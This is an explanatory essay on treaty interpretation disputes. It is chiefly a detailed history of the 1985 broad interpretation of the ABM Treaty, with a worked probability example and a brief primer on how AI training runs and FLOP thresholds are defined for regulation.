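# Treaty interpretation disputes: from the ABM Treaty's "broad interpretation" to the definition of a frontier AI training run

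## How a disagreement over treaty wording can look like cheating

A treaty interpretation dispute is a disagreement between states about what a treaty that binds them both allows. These disputes arise under all kinds of treaties, but they are especially damaging in arms control, where each side is already watching the other for signs of cheating. The best-known case concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985 the American government reinterpreted the treaty as permitting it to develop and test new kinds of defence in space. Since 2023 lawmakers and treaty drafters have faced a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence, because many of their rules apply to the training of large AI models and people disagree about where training begins and ends.

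Suppose two rival states have a treaty forbidding either to test "components" of a missile defence in space. One of them puts a laser in orbit and burns a hole in a target. Its lawyers approved the test in advance because they reasoned that a device is a component only if it can do the job it would have in a working defence, and this laser is far too weak to stop a missile. The rival's satellites detect the orbiting laser and the damage to the target, and its government concludes that the other side has tested a banned weapon. Both governments may be sincere in their views of whether the test broke the treaty.

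According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), Congress held the Reagan administration to the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty, and the administration then set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each planned test against internal rules. The unit cleared tests on the ground that the device lacked the power, or some other feature, that a real component would need. The testers knew about these limits, but an outsider could not necessarily see them, and the rules were classified. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but they doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

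### Three explanations for the same act

States sometimes knowingly do what a treaty forbids. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped the size of warships, and *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia*, each about 20% larger than its government had announced. These were not disagreements over wording, because each government announced one tonnage and built another.

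Parties can also honestly disagree about what a treaty means. The same naval treaty barred Japan from fortifying the Pacific islands it governed, but its drafters did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so two careful lawyers could reach different conclusions about the same harbour. Chayes and Chayes trace gaps like this to several causes. Drafters fail to foresee a case, or they foresee it, cannot agree, and cover it with a phrase that each side can read its own way. Technology and politics also change after the signing. The result is a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody can say precisely what the treaty permits.

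A dispute can also begin with a convenient reading, where a government wants to do something and then finds an interpretation that allows it. In the Nixon years American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese imports, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the time, prohibited import quotas. American trade lawyers came up with the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers promised to limit their own sales, so the United States imposed no quota itself. Chayes and Chayes ask whether the arrangement broke the treaty and leave the question open, which seems right, because a convenient reading can also be the correct one. A court would mostly care whether the reading was correct, but a rival also has to consider the motive, because it helps predict what the other side will do next.

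Good faith and evasion mix within a single government, where some officials believe the legal argument and others merely need it. Chayes and Chayes concede in a footnote that both are often present. Their example of American silo shelters shows how little an outsider can do to tell them apart. A 1972 agreement on offensive missiles banned "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification, and in its early years the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while crews worked on them. A shelter that keeps out the weather hides a silo just as well as one built to hide it. The word "deliberate" made the shelters' legality depend on their purpose, which satellite photographs could not show. The parties settled the matter only in a later treaty, which prohibited shelters that impede verification.

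The observer also learns little from the other side's legal argument, because a caught cheater has every reason to produce one. A court would settle such a dispute within a country, but as Chayes and Chayes note, compulsory judgment is generally unavailable between states, and a state acting in good faith may simply keep to its position and try to persuade the others. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* cites an exception, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which declared Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 to be in violation of their nuclear inspection agreements. The agency's statute explicitly empowers the board to make such findings. Two rivals with a bilateral treaty will often have no comparable body to rule on violations.

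### How international law reads a treaty

States share a method for arguing about what a treaty means, set out in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which opened for signature in 1969 and took effect in 1980. Article 31 requires the reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, starting from the "ordinary meaning" of its words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. If the parties meant a term in a special sense, that sense prevails.

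Under Article 31, a reader also considers later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and subsequent practice, which is what the parties did and said under the treaty after signing it. Practice counts under this article only if it establishes that the parties agree on the meaning. Article 32 allows a reader to use the negotiating record, such as drafts, notes and cables, to confirm a meaning already reached, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Chayes and Chayes observe that lawyers in the United States use the negotiating history much more freely.

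The Convention does not apply to treaties that states concluded before it took effect for them, which seems to exclude the ABM Treaty. But Articles 31 and 32 also bind states as customary international law, the body of rules that arises from general state practice. *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), a UN General Assembly resolution, states this position in a set of conclusions by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject. Several of the conclusions matter for weapons and for software. Interpretation is "a single combined operation", so a lawyer cannot rely on dictionary definitions alone. Silence may count as acceptance of another party's practice when the circumstances call for a reaction. Later practice can help to show whether the parties meant a term to evolve over time, which is often the central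 question when a new technology appears. The conduct of private companies is not itself subsequent practice, although it may be relevant in assessing what the states did.

In the case of the imaginary laser, this method supports arguments on both sides. In ordinary speech a component is a part of something, which does not settle whether a part too weak to work still counts. The treaty's purpose favours the objecting state if the treaty was meant to keep both sides far from a working defence. Practice might favour the testing state if it had flown weak lasers for years and its rival had watched without complaint. The negotiating record might contain an early draft with a power limit that the parties later deleted. The objecting state would argue that the parties had rejected an exemption for weak devices, and the testing state would argue that they had thought the exemption too obvious to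 write down.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a bilateral treaty may suspend or terminate it if the other party commits a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A state that mistakes a different interpretation for a breach may therefore stop observing the treaty in the belief that it is legally entitled to, and the other state will see this as cheating too. The Convention slows this process somewhat by requiring the accusing state to give notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

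### What an observer can infer from one test

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how wrong the observer can be. Before the test, the rival's analysts think there is a 20% chance that the other state is cheating. They think a cheater would have an 80% chance of running such a test, and a compliant state a 2% chance.

Out of 1,000 imagined cases, 200 involve a cheater, and 160 of those produce the test. The other 800 involve a compliant state, and 16 of those produce it. So the test appears in 176 cases, and in 160 of them the state is cheating, which is about 91%. In general, if p is the prior chance of cheating, a the probability that a cheater runs the test and b the probability that a compliant state does, then

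P(cheating, given the test) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

Suppose a compliant state reads the treaty as allowing the test. It then has no legal reason to hold back, and b rises from 0.02 to, say, 0.4. The test now appears in 320 of the 800 compliant cases, so the chance of cheating is 160 out of 480, or about 33%. Analysts unaware of this reading will still use 0.02 and report 91%. Their satellite data and arithmetic are correct, but their value for b is wrong, and better photographs would not correct it.

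If the analysts treat a second test as fresh evidence of the same strength, their estimate rises above 99%, but with the correct value of b it reaches only 50%. Cheaters usually prefer to hide, so a may be lower than 0.8 for a test in plain view. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the chance of cheating falls to about 11%, below the analysts' starting estimate.

The 20% is itself open to argument. Here is the same calculation, with a back at 0.8, for other starting points:

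| Chance of cheating before the test | After the test, no rival reading (b = 0.02) | After the test, rival reading (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 10% |
| 20% | 91% | 33% |
| 50% | 98% | 67% |

The starting figure is hard to set. Chayes and Chayes maintain that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general. As a working assumption, they take it that states tend to comply, and they think wilful violations are infrequent. Downs and colleagues reply that most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record under easy treaties is poor evidence about a demanding one. They also warn against attributing too much to ambiguity. The Washington Naval Treaty left some terms undefined, but its parties were knowingly breaking other clauses at the same time. The example is consistent with that warning, because a rival reading weakens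 the evidence of cheating but still leaves the probability at 33%, up from 20%.

The calculation cannot distinguish a state that sincerely holds its reading of the treaty from one that adopted it for convenience. Both would be about equally likely to run the test, so observing the test doesn't change their relative odds. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the government held its reading before it had anything to test, or whether it would let its rival use the same reading.

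### The stages of AI training and the FLOP count

The AI disputes involve several technical terms. A modern AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are "weights" that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts the parameters so that the model makes fewer mistakes. A training run is a computation that does this. Pretraining is the first and usually general stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. Usage varies, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against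 Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of fine-tuning. Continued pretraining, the further training of an existing model on broad data, is hard to classify because it uses the same method as pretraining but happens afterward. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or internal probabilities of another, the teacher. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, so distillation on a teacher's written answers is also training on synthetic data.

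Regulators measure the computation used in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications. FLOP here is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, whereas operations per second is a speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes the safety report. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much, and 20,000 such chips would need about 58 days.

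A rule can set a limit in FLOP, but someone still has to decide which operations count towards it. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same fundamental operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. An inspector who could count every calculation in a data centre would still have to ask the developer, or read its files, to learn which stage was under way. The boundary between pretraining and later stages now matters more because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model.

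## What the ABM Treaty said about future technologies, 1972 to 1985

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty had to write rules for a technology that was bound to change. In the 1960s both superpowers were working on interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union was installing some around Moscow. Each government relied on its ability to strike back after an attack, so a defence on one side gave the other a reason to build more missiles or to put several warheads on each. Such a defence could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a state that struck first might hope to stop the weakened retaliation with its interceptors.

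The United States proposed limits on missile defences in 1967. The Soviet government answered that the talks should cover offensive weapons too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. Negotiations began in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its preamble describes limits on defences as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

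The treaty at first allowed each side 200 interceptors. In the letter submitting it to Nixon, the State Department (1972) reported that the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles on the day of signing. If it had fired a missile from every launcher and each Soviet interceptor had destroyed one, more than 850 would still have got through, not counting missiles launched from submarines.

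### What each clause allowed

Article I banned any defence of a party's whole territory, and any "base" for one. Article II described an ABM system as one meant to "counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". The words "currently consisting of" follow after a comma and introduce a list of three components: ABM interceptor missiles, ABM launchers and ABM radars.

Article III prohibited each party from deploying ABM systems except in two areas, one around its capital and one containing silos for intercontinental missiles, each with a radius of 150 kilometres. Each area could hold up to 100 launchers, 100 interceptors and a limited set of radars. In a 1974 protocol, the parties reduced the limit to one area each. Because the exceptions covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, neither side could deploy a laser defence even inside a permitted area.

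Article IV exempted systems "used for development or testing" from these limits if they stayed within agreed test ranges, where each side could have up to 15 launchers in total. The American ranges were at White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet range was near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan.

In Article V, each party undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. This ban did not cover fixed land-based systems. If the article had banned only deployment, a state could have openly built and tested mobile launchers, then quickly spread them across the country with little warning. Weapons in orbit would cover the whole country from the start.

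The heads of the two delegations also initialled a set of agreed statements on the day of signing. One of them, Agreed Statement D, deals with future technology. Its text appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), and it has three parts:

- Its stated purpose is to "insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems except as Article III provides.
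- It applies if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future" and include components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars.
- In that event, "specific limitations on such systems and their components would be subject to discussion" under Article XIII and agreement under Article XIV.

Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance and ambiguous situations, and Article XIV governed amendments. A state that wanted to deploy a laser defence therefore needed the other's consent.

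American lawyers and officials later argued bitterly over these clauses, but Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, points out that they agreed on most of what the treaty meant. Everyone accepted that research was legal for every kind of defence. For the later stages, their positions come to this:

| Kind of defence | Development and testing | Deployment |
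|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed within Article III's limits |
| Fixed on land, other physical principles | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned without a further agreement |
| At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land, 1972 technology | Banned | Banned |
| At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land, other physical principles | Disputed from 1985 | Banned without a further agreement |

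### The gap between Article V and Agreed Statement D

The entry is disputed because Article V bans weapons according to where they are based, while Agreed Statement D covers them according to how they work. An orbiting laser weapon falls under both. But Article V does not mention new physical principles, Agreed Statement D does not mention space or testing, and neither document explains how the two clauses relate.

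Whether the ABM Treaty banned developing and testing an anti-missile laser in orbit depends largely on the phrase "currently consisting of", which introduces Article II's list of interceptors, launchers and radars. Under the narrow interpretation, the list only records what ABM systems were made of in 1972. Any system built to counter strategic missiles is then an ABM system, whatever its technology, and Article V bans developing and testing the laser. Under the broad interpretation, the list is part of the definition, so Article V covers only those three components, and only Agreed Statement D restricts the laser. A government could then develop and test it in space but not deploy it. The Reagan administration adopted the broad interpretation in October 1985, citing the negotiating record as well as the text.

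Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, suggests two definitions of an ABM system, either of which would have settled whether the treaty covered new technology. The treaty could have excluded it by defining an ABM system as "any current system" to counter strategic missiles, or included it by defining one as any system for that purpose "whether based on current or new physical principles or technologies."

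The State Department's letter of June 1972 is the fullest official explanation from the time, and it contains support for both sides of the later dispute. In a passage on future systems, the letter explains that Article II defines an ABM system "in terms of its function" and merely notes what such systems currently consist of, which is the premise of the narrow interpretation. But the same passage discusses only deploying future systems, not developing or testing them. Similarly, a summary near the start lists the development, testing and deployment of sea-, air-, space- and mobile land-based systems as prohibited, but lists only deployment for systems with "new types of basic components". Read as a whole, the letter favours the narrow interpretation, since a functional definition carries over into Article V. However, a senator who wanted to know whether the United States could test a laser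 in orbit would have had to combine two passages to work it out.

### Three undefined terms

The narrow interpretation still left open when a project became "development", a term the treaty does not define. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972 that the treaty permitted research "short of field testing of a prototype ABM system or component", according to the Defense Department's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). Engineers could therefore fire a laser in a laboratory, but they could not field-test a prototype or a breadboard, which is a rougher working model. A ban on research would have been very hard to verify, because satellites can photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory. The Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this meaning of "development", but neither side sought a formal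 agreement on it.

*Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (Van Cleave, 1972), a transcript from the same committee's hearings that July, lists Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, as present. By 1985 Perle was an assistant secretary of defense, and Irish traces the broad interpretation to Perle's office.

The word "component" was harder to define for new technology than for old. Article II names three components and specifies that they count even when they are under construction, undergoing testing or mothballed, but it gives no test for recognizing a component that works in a new way. The phrase "capable of substituting for" in Agreed Statement D helps a little. The State Department concluded from it, in its letter, that a side could use other devices as "adjuncts" to an ABM system if they could not replace an interceptor,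 launcher or radar. Under that rule, an infrared sensor that helps a radar find its target is an adjunct, but it counts as a component if it is good enough to make the radar unnecessary. The distinction depends on performance, which a device's owner knows much better than an observer does.

The third term, "tested in an ABM mode", appears in Article II. If a type of missile or radar had been tested this way, any missile or radar of that type counted as an ABM component, even if it was built for another purpose, such as defense against aircraft. In a unilateral statement in April 1972, the American delegation gave examples of what it would treat as such a test. They included flying an interceptor against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile, and using a radar to take measurements on such a target as it re-entered the atmosphere.

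The parties filled part of this gap on 1 November 1978, when their representatives on the Standing Consultative Commission initialled an agreed statement on the term. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) set out the accompanying understandings for the American side. Radars built and used only as instruments for weapons tests did not count, although the larger ones had to stay at the ABM test ranges. A radar also did not become suspect merely because a strategic missile passed through its field of view. The parties would take any remaining doubts to the commission. They were still working this way in June 1985, when they signed another common understanding on the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. The two governments therefore had a working procedure for clarifying the treaty's terms and used it for narrow technical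 questions, but they reached no comparable agreement on "develop".

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

For a decade the gap had little practical importance, because neither side was close to testing a new kind of defence in space. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Two study groups examined the idea, and in January 1984 the Defense Department began a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". It was meant to let a future president and Congress decide by the early 1990s whether to develop and deploy a defence against ballistic missiles.

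The planners had in mind a layered defence. The first layer would attack missiles during the few minutes when their engines were burning, the next layers would attack the warheads as they separated and coasted through space, and the last would attack any that remained as they fell towards their targets. To reach a missile just after launch from deep inside the Soviet Union, a defender would need weapons in space, or at least mirrors there to redirect a beam from the ground. The first layer, the most ambitious part of the plan, therefore depended on the kind of basing that Article V prohibited.

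The *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* divided the research into five areas:

- sensors to detect and track missiles and check whether they had been destroyed
- directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams
- kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a target by hitting it
- the computers and communications needed to run a battle
- supporting work on matters such as power supplies in space and protecting the system from attack

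The administration planned to spend about $26 billion over five years, but in the first year Congress provided $1.4 billion of the almost $1.8 billion requested.

Much of this work was plainly legal. The treaty allowed laboratory research on any technology, and the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* notes that under the narrow interpretation the administration also prepared field tests of fixed, land-based components that used post-1972 technology. The difficult cases were in the air and in space. The report to Congress lists experiments with two systems of tracking satellites, one to watch missiles as they took off and another to follow them through space. A satellite that only gave early warning did not violate the treaty, but one that could guide interceptors to their targets, as an ABM radar does, would be a space-based component under the narrow interpretation. Engineers could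 keep such an experiment legal by making the sensor less capable, and Chayes and Chayes describe how the Defense Department's lawyers later cleared tests on similar grounds.

The programme also included a "kinetic kill vehicle", a missile that rams its target. Harbour points out that because this is still an interceptor missile, both camps agreed that the treaty banned testing it in space, even though many proposed SDI designs relied on such interceptors. The broad interpretation mattered most for lasers, particle beams and new kinds of sensor.

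### What officials said before October 1985

In early 1985 the administration explained publicly how it would stay within the treaty. The 1985 report to Congress quotes a January White House pamphlet, which states that the treaty prohibits the development, testing and deployment of space-based, air-based, sea-based and mobile land-based systems and components. The pamphlet also cites Smith's 1972 testimony and promises that SDI will consist of research short of the field testing he described. Neither document makes an exception for new physical principles. Since SDI was largely research on such principles, this is strong evidence that officials then assumed Article V covered them. Under the broad interpretation, they would have had no reason to hold laser work to Smith's limit.

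Later statements that year are weaker evidence. In May Reagan signed a classified directive, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), which told officials to stress that the programme's research was "in full compliance with the ABM Treaty" and that the government had not decided to go beyond research. In June the State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) repeated the directive's claim that the programme was "wholly compatible" with the treaty. These assurances fit the narrow interpretation, but a supporter of the broad one could have given them too, because they left open what compliance required.

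The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* had already argued in April 1985 that Article II covered only the technologies of 1972, and that the treaty therefore permitted work on advanced systems. That September, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said instead that the treaty ruled out developing, testing or deploying most defences based on advanced technologies, and that beyond the laboratory the two sides could develop and test only fixed, land-based systems.

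## The 1985 broad interpretation and the legal argument over it

The Reagan administration announced the broad interpretation on Sunday 6 October 1985, when Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, told NBC's *Meet the Press* that the ABM Treaty was "very explicit" about defences using new physical concepts. McFarlane said that research, testing and development were "approved and authorized by the treaty" and that only deployment was ruled out. According to Harbour, the public record does not show whether McFarlane had cleared the statement with Reagan, and the statement surprised George Shultz, the secretary of state.

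### From the broadcast to Shultz's speech

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan and Shultz on arms control, was less sure of the law. The day after the broadcast, he told McFarlane in a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that the legal issue was "ambiguous". Until then, officials had told Congress and the allies that Article V covered every kind of component, including those based on other physical principles. Some lawyers still thought so, accepting that Agreed Statement D anticipated the creation of new systems but reading the treaty as a whole to confine development and testing to fixed sites on land. Others replied that neither the treaty's language nor the negotiating record required this.

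The word "broader" has opposite meanings in these documents. Nitze used it for the restrictive reading, because that reading gives the treaty's prohibitions a wider reach. Four days later Reagan used it for the permissive reading, which gave the United States wider authority to test.

Nitze's memorandum is valuable evidence because he wrote it in private and had taken part in the negotiations. It confirms that the broad interpretation was a change of position and shows that the government's doubts about the old position were real. But Nitze was mainly advising McFarlane on what it would be wise to say that week, and he reported the lawyers' disagreement without settling it.

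Nitze was much firmer on policy. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to claim the extra freedom at once. Nitze answered that the planned $26 billion programme fitted within the traditional reading even if Congress funded all of it, so the government would provoke Congress, the allies and Moscow over a right it would not need for some time. A literal reading of single sentences would also weaken the American complaint about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, because that complaint depended on the treaty's general intent. Nitze recommended assuring Congress and the allies that the programme would not expand.

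Reagan met the National Security Planning Group, a committee of the most senior security officials, from 11:03 to noon on 11 October. The State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, a collection of official documents, reports that no minutes were found. In a briefing note for the meeting, McFarlane (1985), in *Meeting With the National Security Planning Group*, told Reagan that the new interpretation "came to light" as officials explored the treaty and its record "for the boundaries of our SDI research program". Shultz was to give a legal assessment, and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, was to join the others in discussing implementation and timing. The slides in the CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985) reproduced the relevant clauses but misquoted Agreed Statement D, turning the treaty's "obligation" not to deploy into an "objective". Another slide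 listed the allies' views, including that the ABM Treaty should be preserved.

The same day, Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 192, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). He conceded that the treaty's ambiguities could keep the legal debate going. But he wrote that the earlier American claims about advanced defences "reflected more our hopes" than what the two sides had agreed, and that the Soviet negotiators had resisted them. He concluded that a "broader interpretation of our authority" was "fully justified". Reagan nevertheless kept the programme on its existing course, provided that it received the support it needed, although this made it slower, more expensive and less technically certain. He had accepted the Pentagon's legal position but followed Nitze's advice on what to do.

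Shultz announced the decision on 14 October in a speech to the North Atlantic Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries. As Harbour recounts, Congress and the allies had reacted to the broadcast with dismay. Shultz repeated that the new interpretation was "fully justified" but called the point moot, because the programme would follow a restrictive interpretation. A later official text, put online by the Reagan Library (2025), states the legal claim more exactly: the treaty allowed development and testing of systems based on other physical principles "regardless of basing mode".

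The secret directive was more conditional than Shultz's speech, which a listener could have taken as a lasting promise. Reagan had written that a day would come when research justified going beyond the restrictions. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), which are not a verbatim record, describe Reagan reading the directive aloud to advisers in February 1987 and concluding that the restraint of 1985 had been temporary.

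### What the Pentagon stood to gain

The Pentagon wanted to stop weakening its experiments to keep them within the narrow interpretation. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Presidential Briefing*, Richard Perle told Reagan in December 1986 that Congress was likely to criticize this as a "sharp practice" for evading the treaty. The alternative was to withdraw from the treaty to test, but Perle doubted that Congress would support that for technology that might fail.

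In February 1987 the Heritage Foundation, which supported the broad interpretation, compared what each reading would allow:

| Device | Narrow interpretation | Broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in space | Observe targets in orbit | Track ballistic missiles in flight |
| Particle beam for telling warheads from decoys | Low power, no independent tracking | Tests at full missile-defence capability |
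| Infrared telescope on a Boeing 767 | Performance below that of a working component | Tests together with a ground-launched interceptor |
| Laser | Weak devices in laboratories, or fixed lasers at agreed ranges | Tests in space, or from the ground at full power with mirrors in space |

Reagan was open about the motive for the broad interpretation. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes him saying at a press conference that the narrow interpretation "could interfere with and set us back". The government had therefore found its new reading when it needed one, which is a reason to examine the reading carefully but does not make it wrong.

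### The argument for the broad interpretation

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former judge, made the fullest case for the broad interpretation in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986, and followed it with further studies in 1987. He started from Article II, arguing in a passage Harbour quotes that an ABM system is one that performs the stated function "and that consists of the type of components that existed 'currently.'" On this reading, an orbiting laser is not an ABM system, because it performs the function but does not consist of those types of components. Sofaer added that the treaty regularly uses "ABM system" and "components" where the parties plainly had 1972 technology in mind. Harbour agrees about some of these passages, such as Article III's permission to deploy certain launchers and radars.

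Agreed Statement D gives the broad reading more support. If Articles III and V already covered every future technology, the parties had little reason to write a separate statement about it, and lawyers usually presume that each provision has some effect. The Heritage Foundation also counts five provisions, including Agreed Statement D, that restrict only deployment, while others name development and testing as well, so the drafters evidently knew how to ban testing when they wanted to. According to Nitze's memorandum, both governments accepted that the word "create" could include research, development and testing. Because Agreed Statement D anticipates the creation of new systems but restricts only their deployment, it can naturally be read as leaving their creation unrestricted.

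Supporters also cited the second paragraph of Article V, which bans automatic and semi-automatic systems for rapidly reloading launchers. In a summary that McConnell (1987) put into the Congressional Record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee pointed out that a laser can fire continuously. It would be strange to forbid a fast-reloading launcher and ignore a weapon that needs no reloading, unless the drafters were thinking only of missiles.

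The staff also relied on the negotiating record. By their account, the Soviet draft limited the term "ABM system" to interceptors, launchers and radars. The Soviets accepted the phrase "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured them that the parties would settle limits on future systems elsewhere, and they repeatedly kept explicit limits on such systems out of Article V. On this reading, Agreed Statement D was the only commitment the Soviets ever made about new technology.

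This leads to an argument from reciprocity, which is that if the Soviet Union had not accepted a ban on testing lasers in space, the United States could not have enforced one against it and should not be bound alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* quoted Nitze telling reporters in 1987, "The Soviets did not bind themselves to the narrow view." The Senate staff added a presumption in favour of sovereignty, under which the reader of an unclear treaty should hesitate to find an indefinite limit on a state's right to defend itself.

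### The reply from the treaty's text

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes opposed Sofaer in the same journal. Other critics included the lawyer Alan Sherr and several of the treaty's negotiators, among them Gerard Smith, Raymond Garthoff and John Rhinelander. They argued that Article II defines an ABM system by its function, that Agreed Statement D supplements the treaty's bans, and that both governments had acted accordingly.

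The word "currently" is their best evidence in Article II. A tax on "vehicles for carrying passengers, currently consisting of cars and buses" would ordinarily apply to a new kind of passenger vehicle. Rhinelander and James Rubin, whom Harbour quotes, argued that if the list had been closed, "the word 'currently' would not be necessary." Harbour also cites the comma before the phrase, which in English marks added information rather than a restriction. The comma deserves less weight because the treaty's Russian text is equally authentic.

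Agreed Statement D is a bigger problem for Sofaer's reading than the comma is. It refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which could not exist if the definition were limited to 1972 components. Sofaer's side might answer that the drafters added the qualifying words because "ABM systems" alone did not cover new technology. But the statement's opening gives its purpose as ensuring that the parties fulfil "the obligation not to deploy" systems except as Article III provides. That makes sense only if Article III already applied to the new systems.

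The broad interpretation also weakens the ban on deployment, which its supporters said they accepted. If "ABM systems" in Article III means only 1972 technology, then only Agreed Statement D restricts the deployment of a laser, and under that statement the parties must discuss and agree on "specific limitations". If the talks failed, there would be no limitations, and a state could argue that it was free to deploy. The Senate staff warned that Moscow might claim a right to deploy new fixed, land-based systems after discussion but without American consent. Under the narrow interpretation, the ban remains in place if talks fail.

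The objection that the narrow interpretation makes Agreed Statement D superfluous is only partly right. Under that interpretation, the parties could develop and test lasers only if they were fixed and land-based, so a statement about future technology needed to deal only with deployment. Article III also banned deployment, so Agreed Statement D does repeat the treaty on that point. But it also sets out a procedure for changing the rule, and negotiators often repeat an obligation when they fear that someone will dispute it. Sofaer's reading creates a redundancy too, because it makes the word "currently" almost unnecessary.

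The reloading clause is weaker evidence. It shows that the drafters were thinking about missiles when they wrote that paragraph, but a rule about reloading launchers would apply only to launchers under either interpretation.

The treaty was still not well drafted. The Heritage Foundation reports that Rhinelander warned fellow negotiators in 1972 about imprecise language, which fits poorly with his later view that the text was clear on its face. The narrow interpretation fits more of the treaty's words, but a reader has to piece it together from several clauses.

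### What the negotiating record adds

In 1985 the negotiating record was secret, so most people had to take the government's word for what the negotiators had said. Burr's guide, published by the National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington, describes 42 documents, many of them declassified cables and memoranda from the talks. The guide is not neutral, since Burr thanks Garthoff for comments and draws on Garthoff's *Policy Versus the Law* (1987), a book against the broad interpretation. It is also incomplete, because some documents remained closed. Readers can still use it to check the administration's account month by month.

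The American position itself changed in the summer of 1971. On 20 July the delegation received the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971), which included a tentative decision that the agreement should not prohibit deploying future kinds of defence. Smith, the chief negotiator, appealed for a ban, and by 12 August President Nixon had approved one. According to Burr, Nixon told the delegation to seek two provisions:

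- a ban on deploying systems that used devices other than interceptors, launchers and radars
- a ban on developing, testing, producing or deploying systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land

Nixon left room for research and development on fixed, land-based lasers, which interested the administration.

These instructions help explain the final text. Agreed Statement D resembles the first provision and mentions only deployment, while Article V resembles the second and covers development and testing. If the Americans wanted to keep land-based lasers and ban space-based ones, one would expect Statement D not to mention testing. But the instructions show only what Washington wanted, and Sofaer's objection was that Moscow had never agreed to it.

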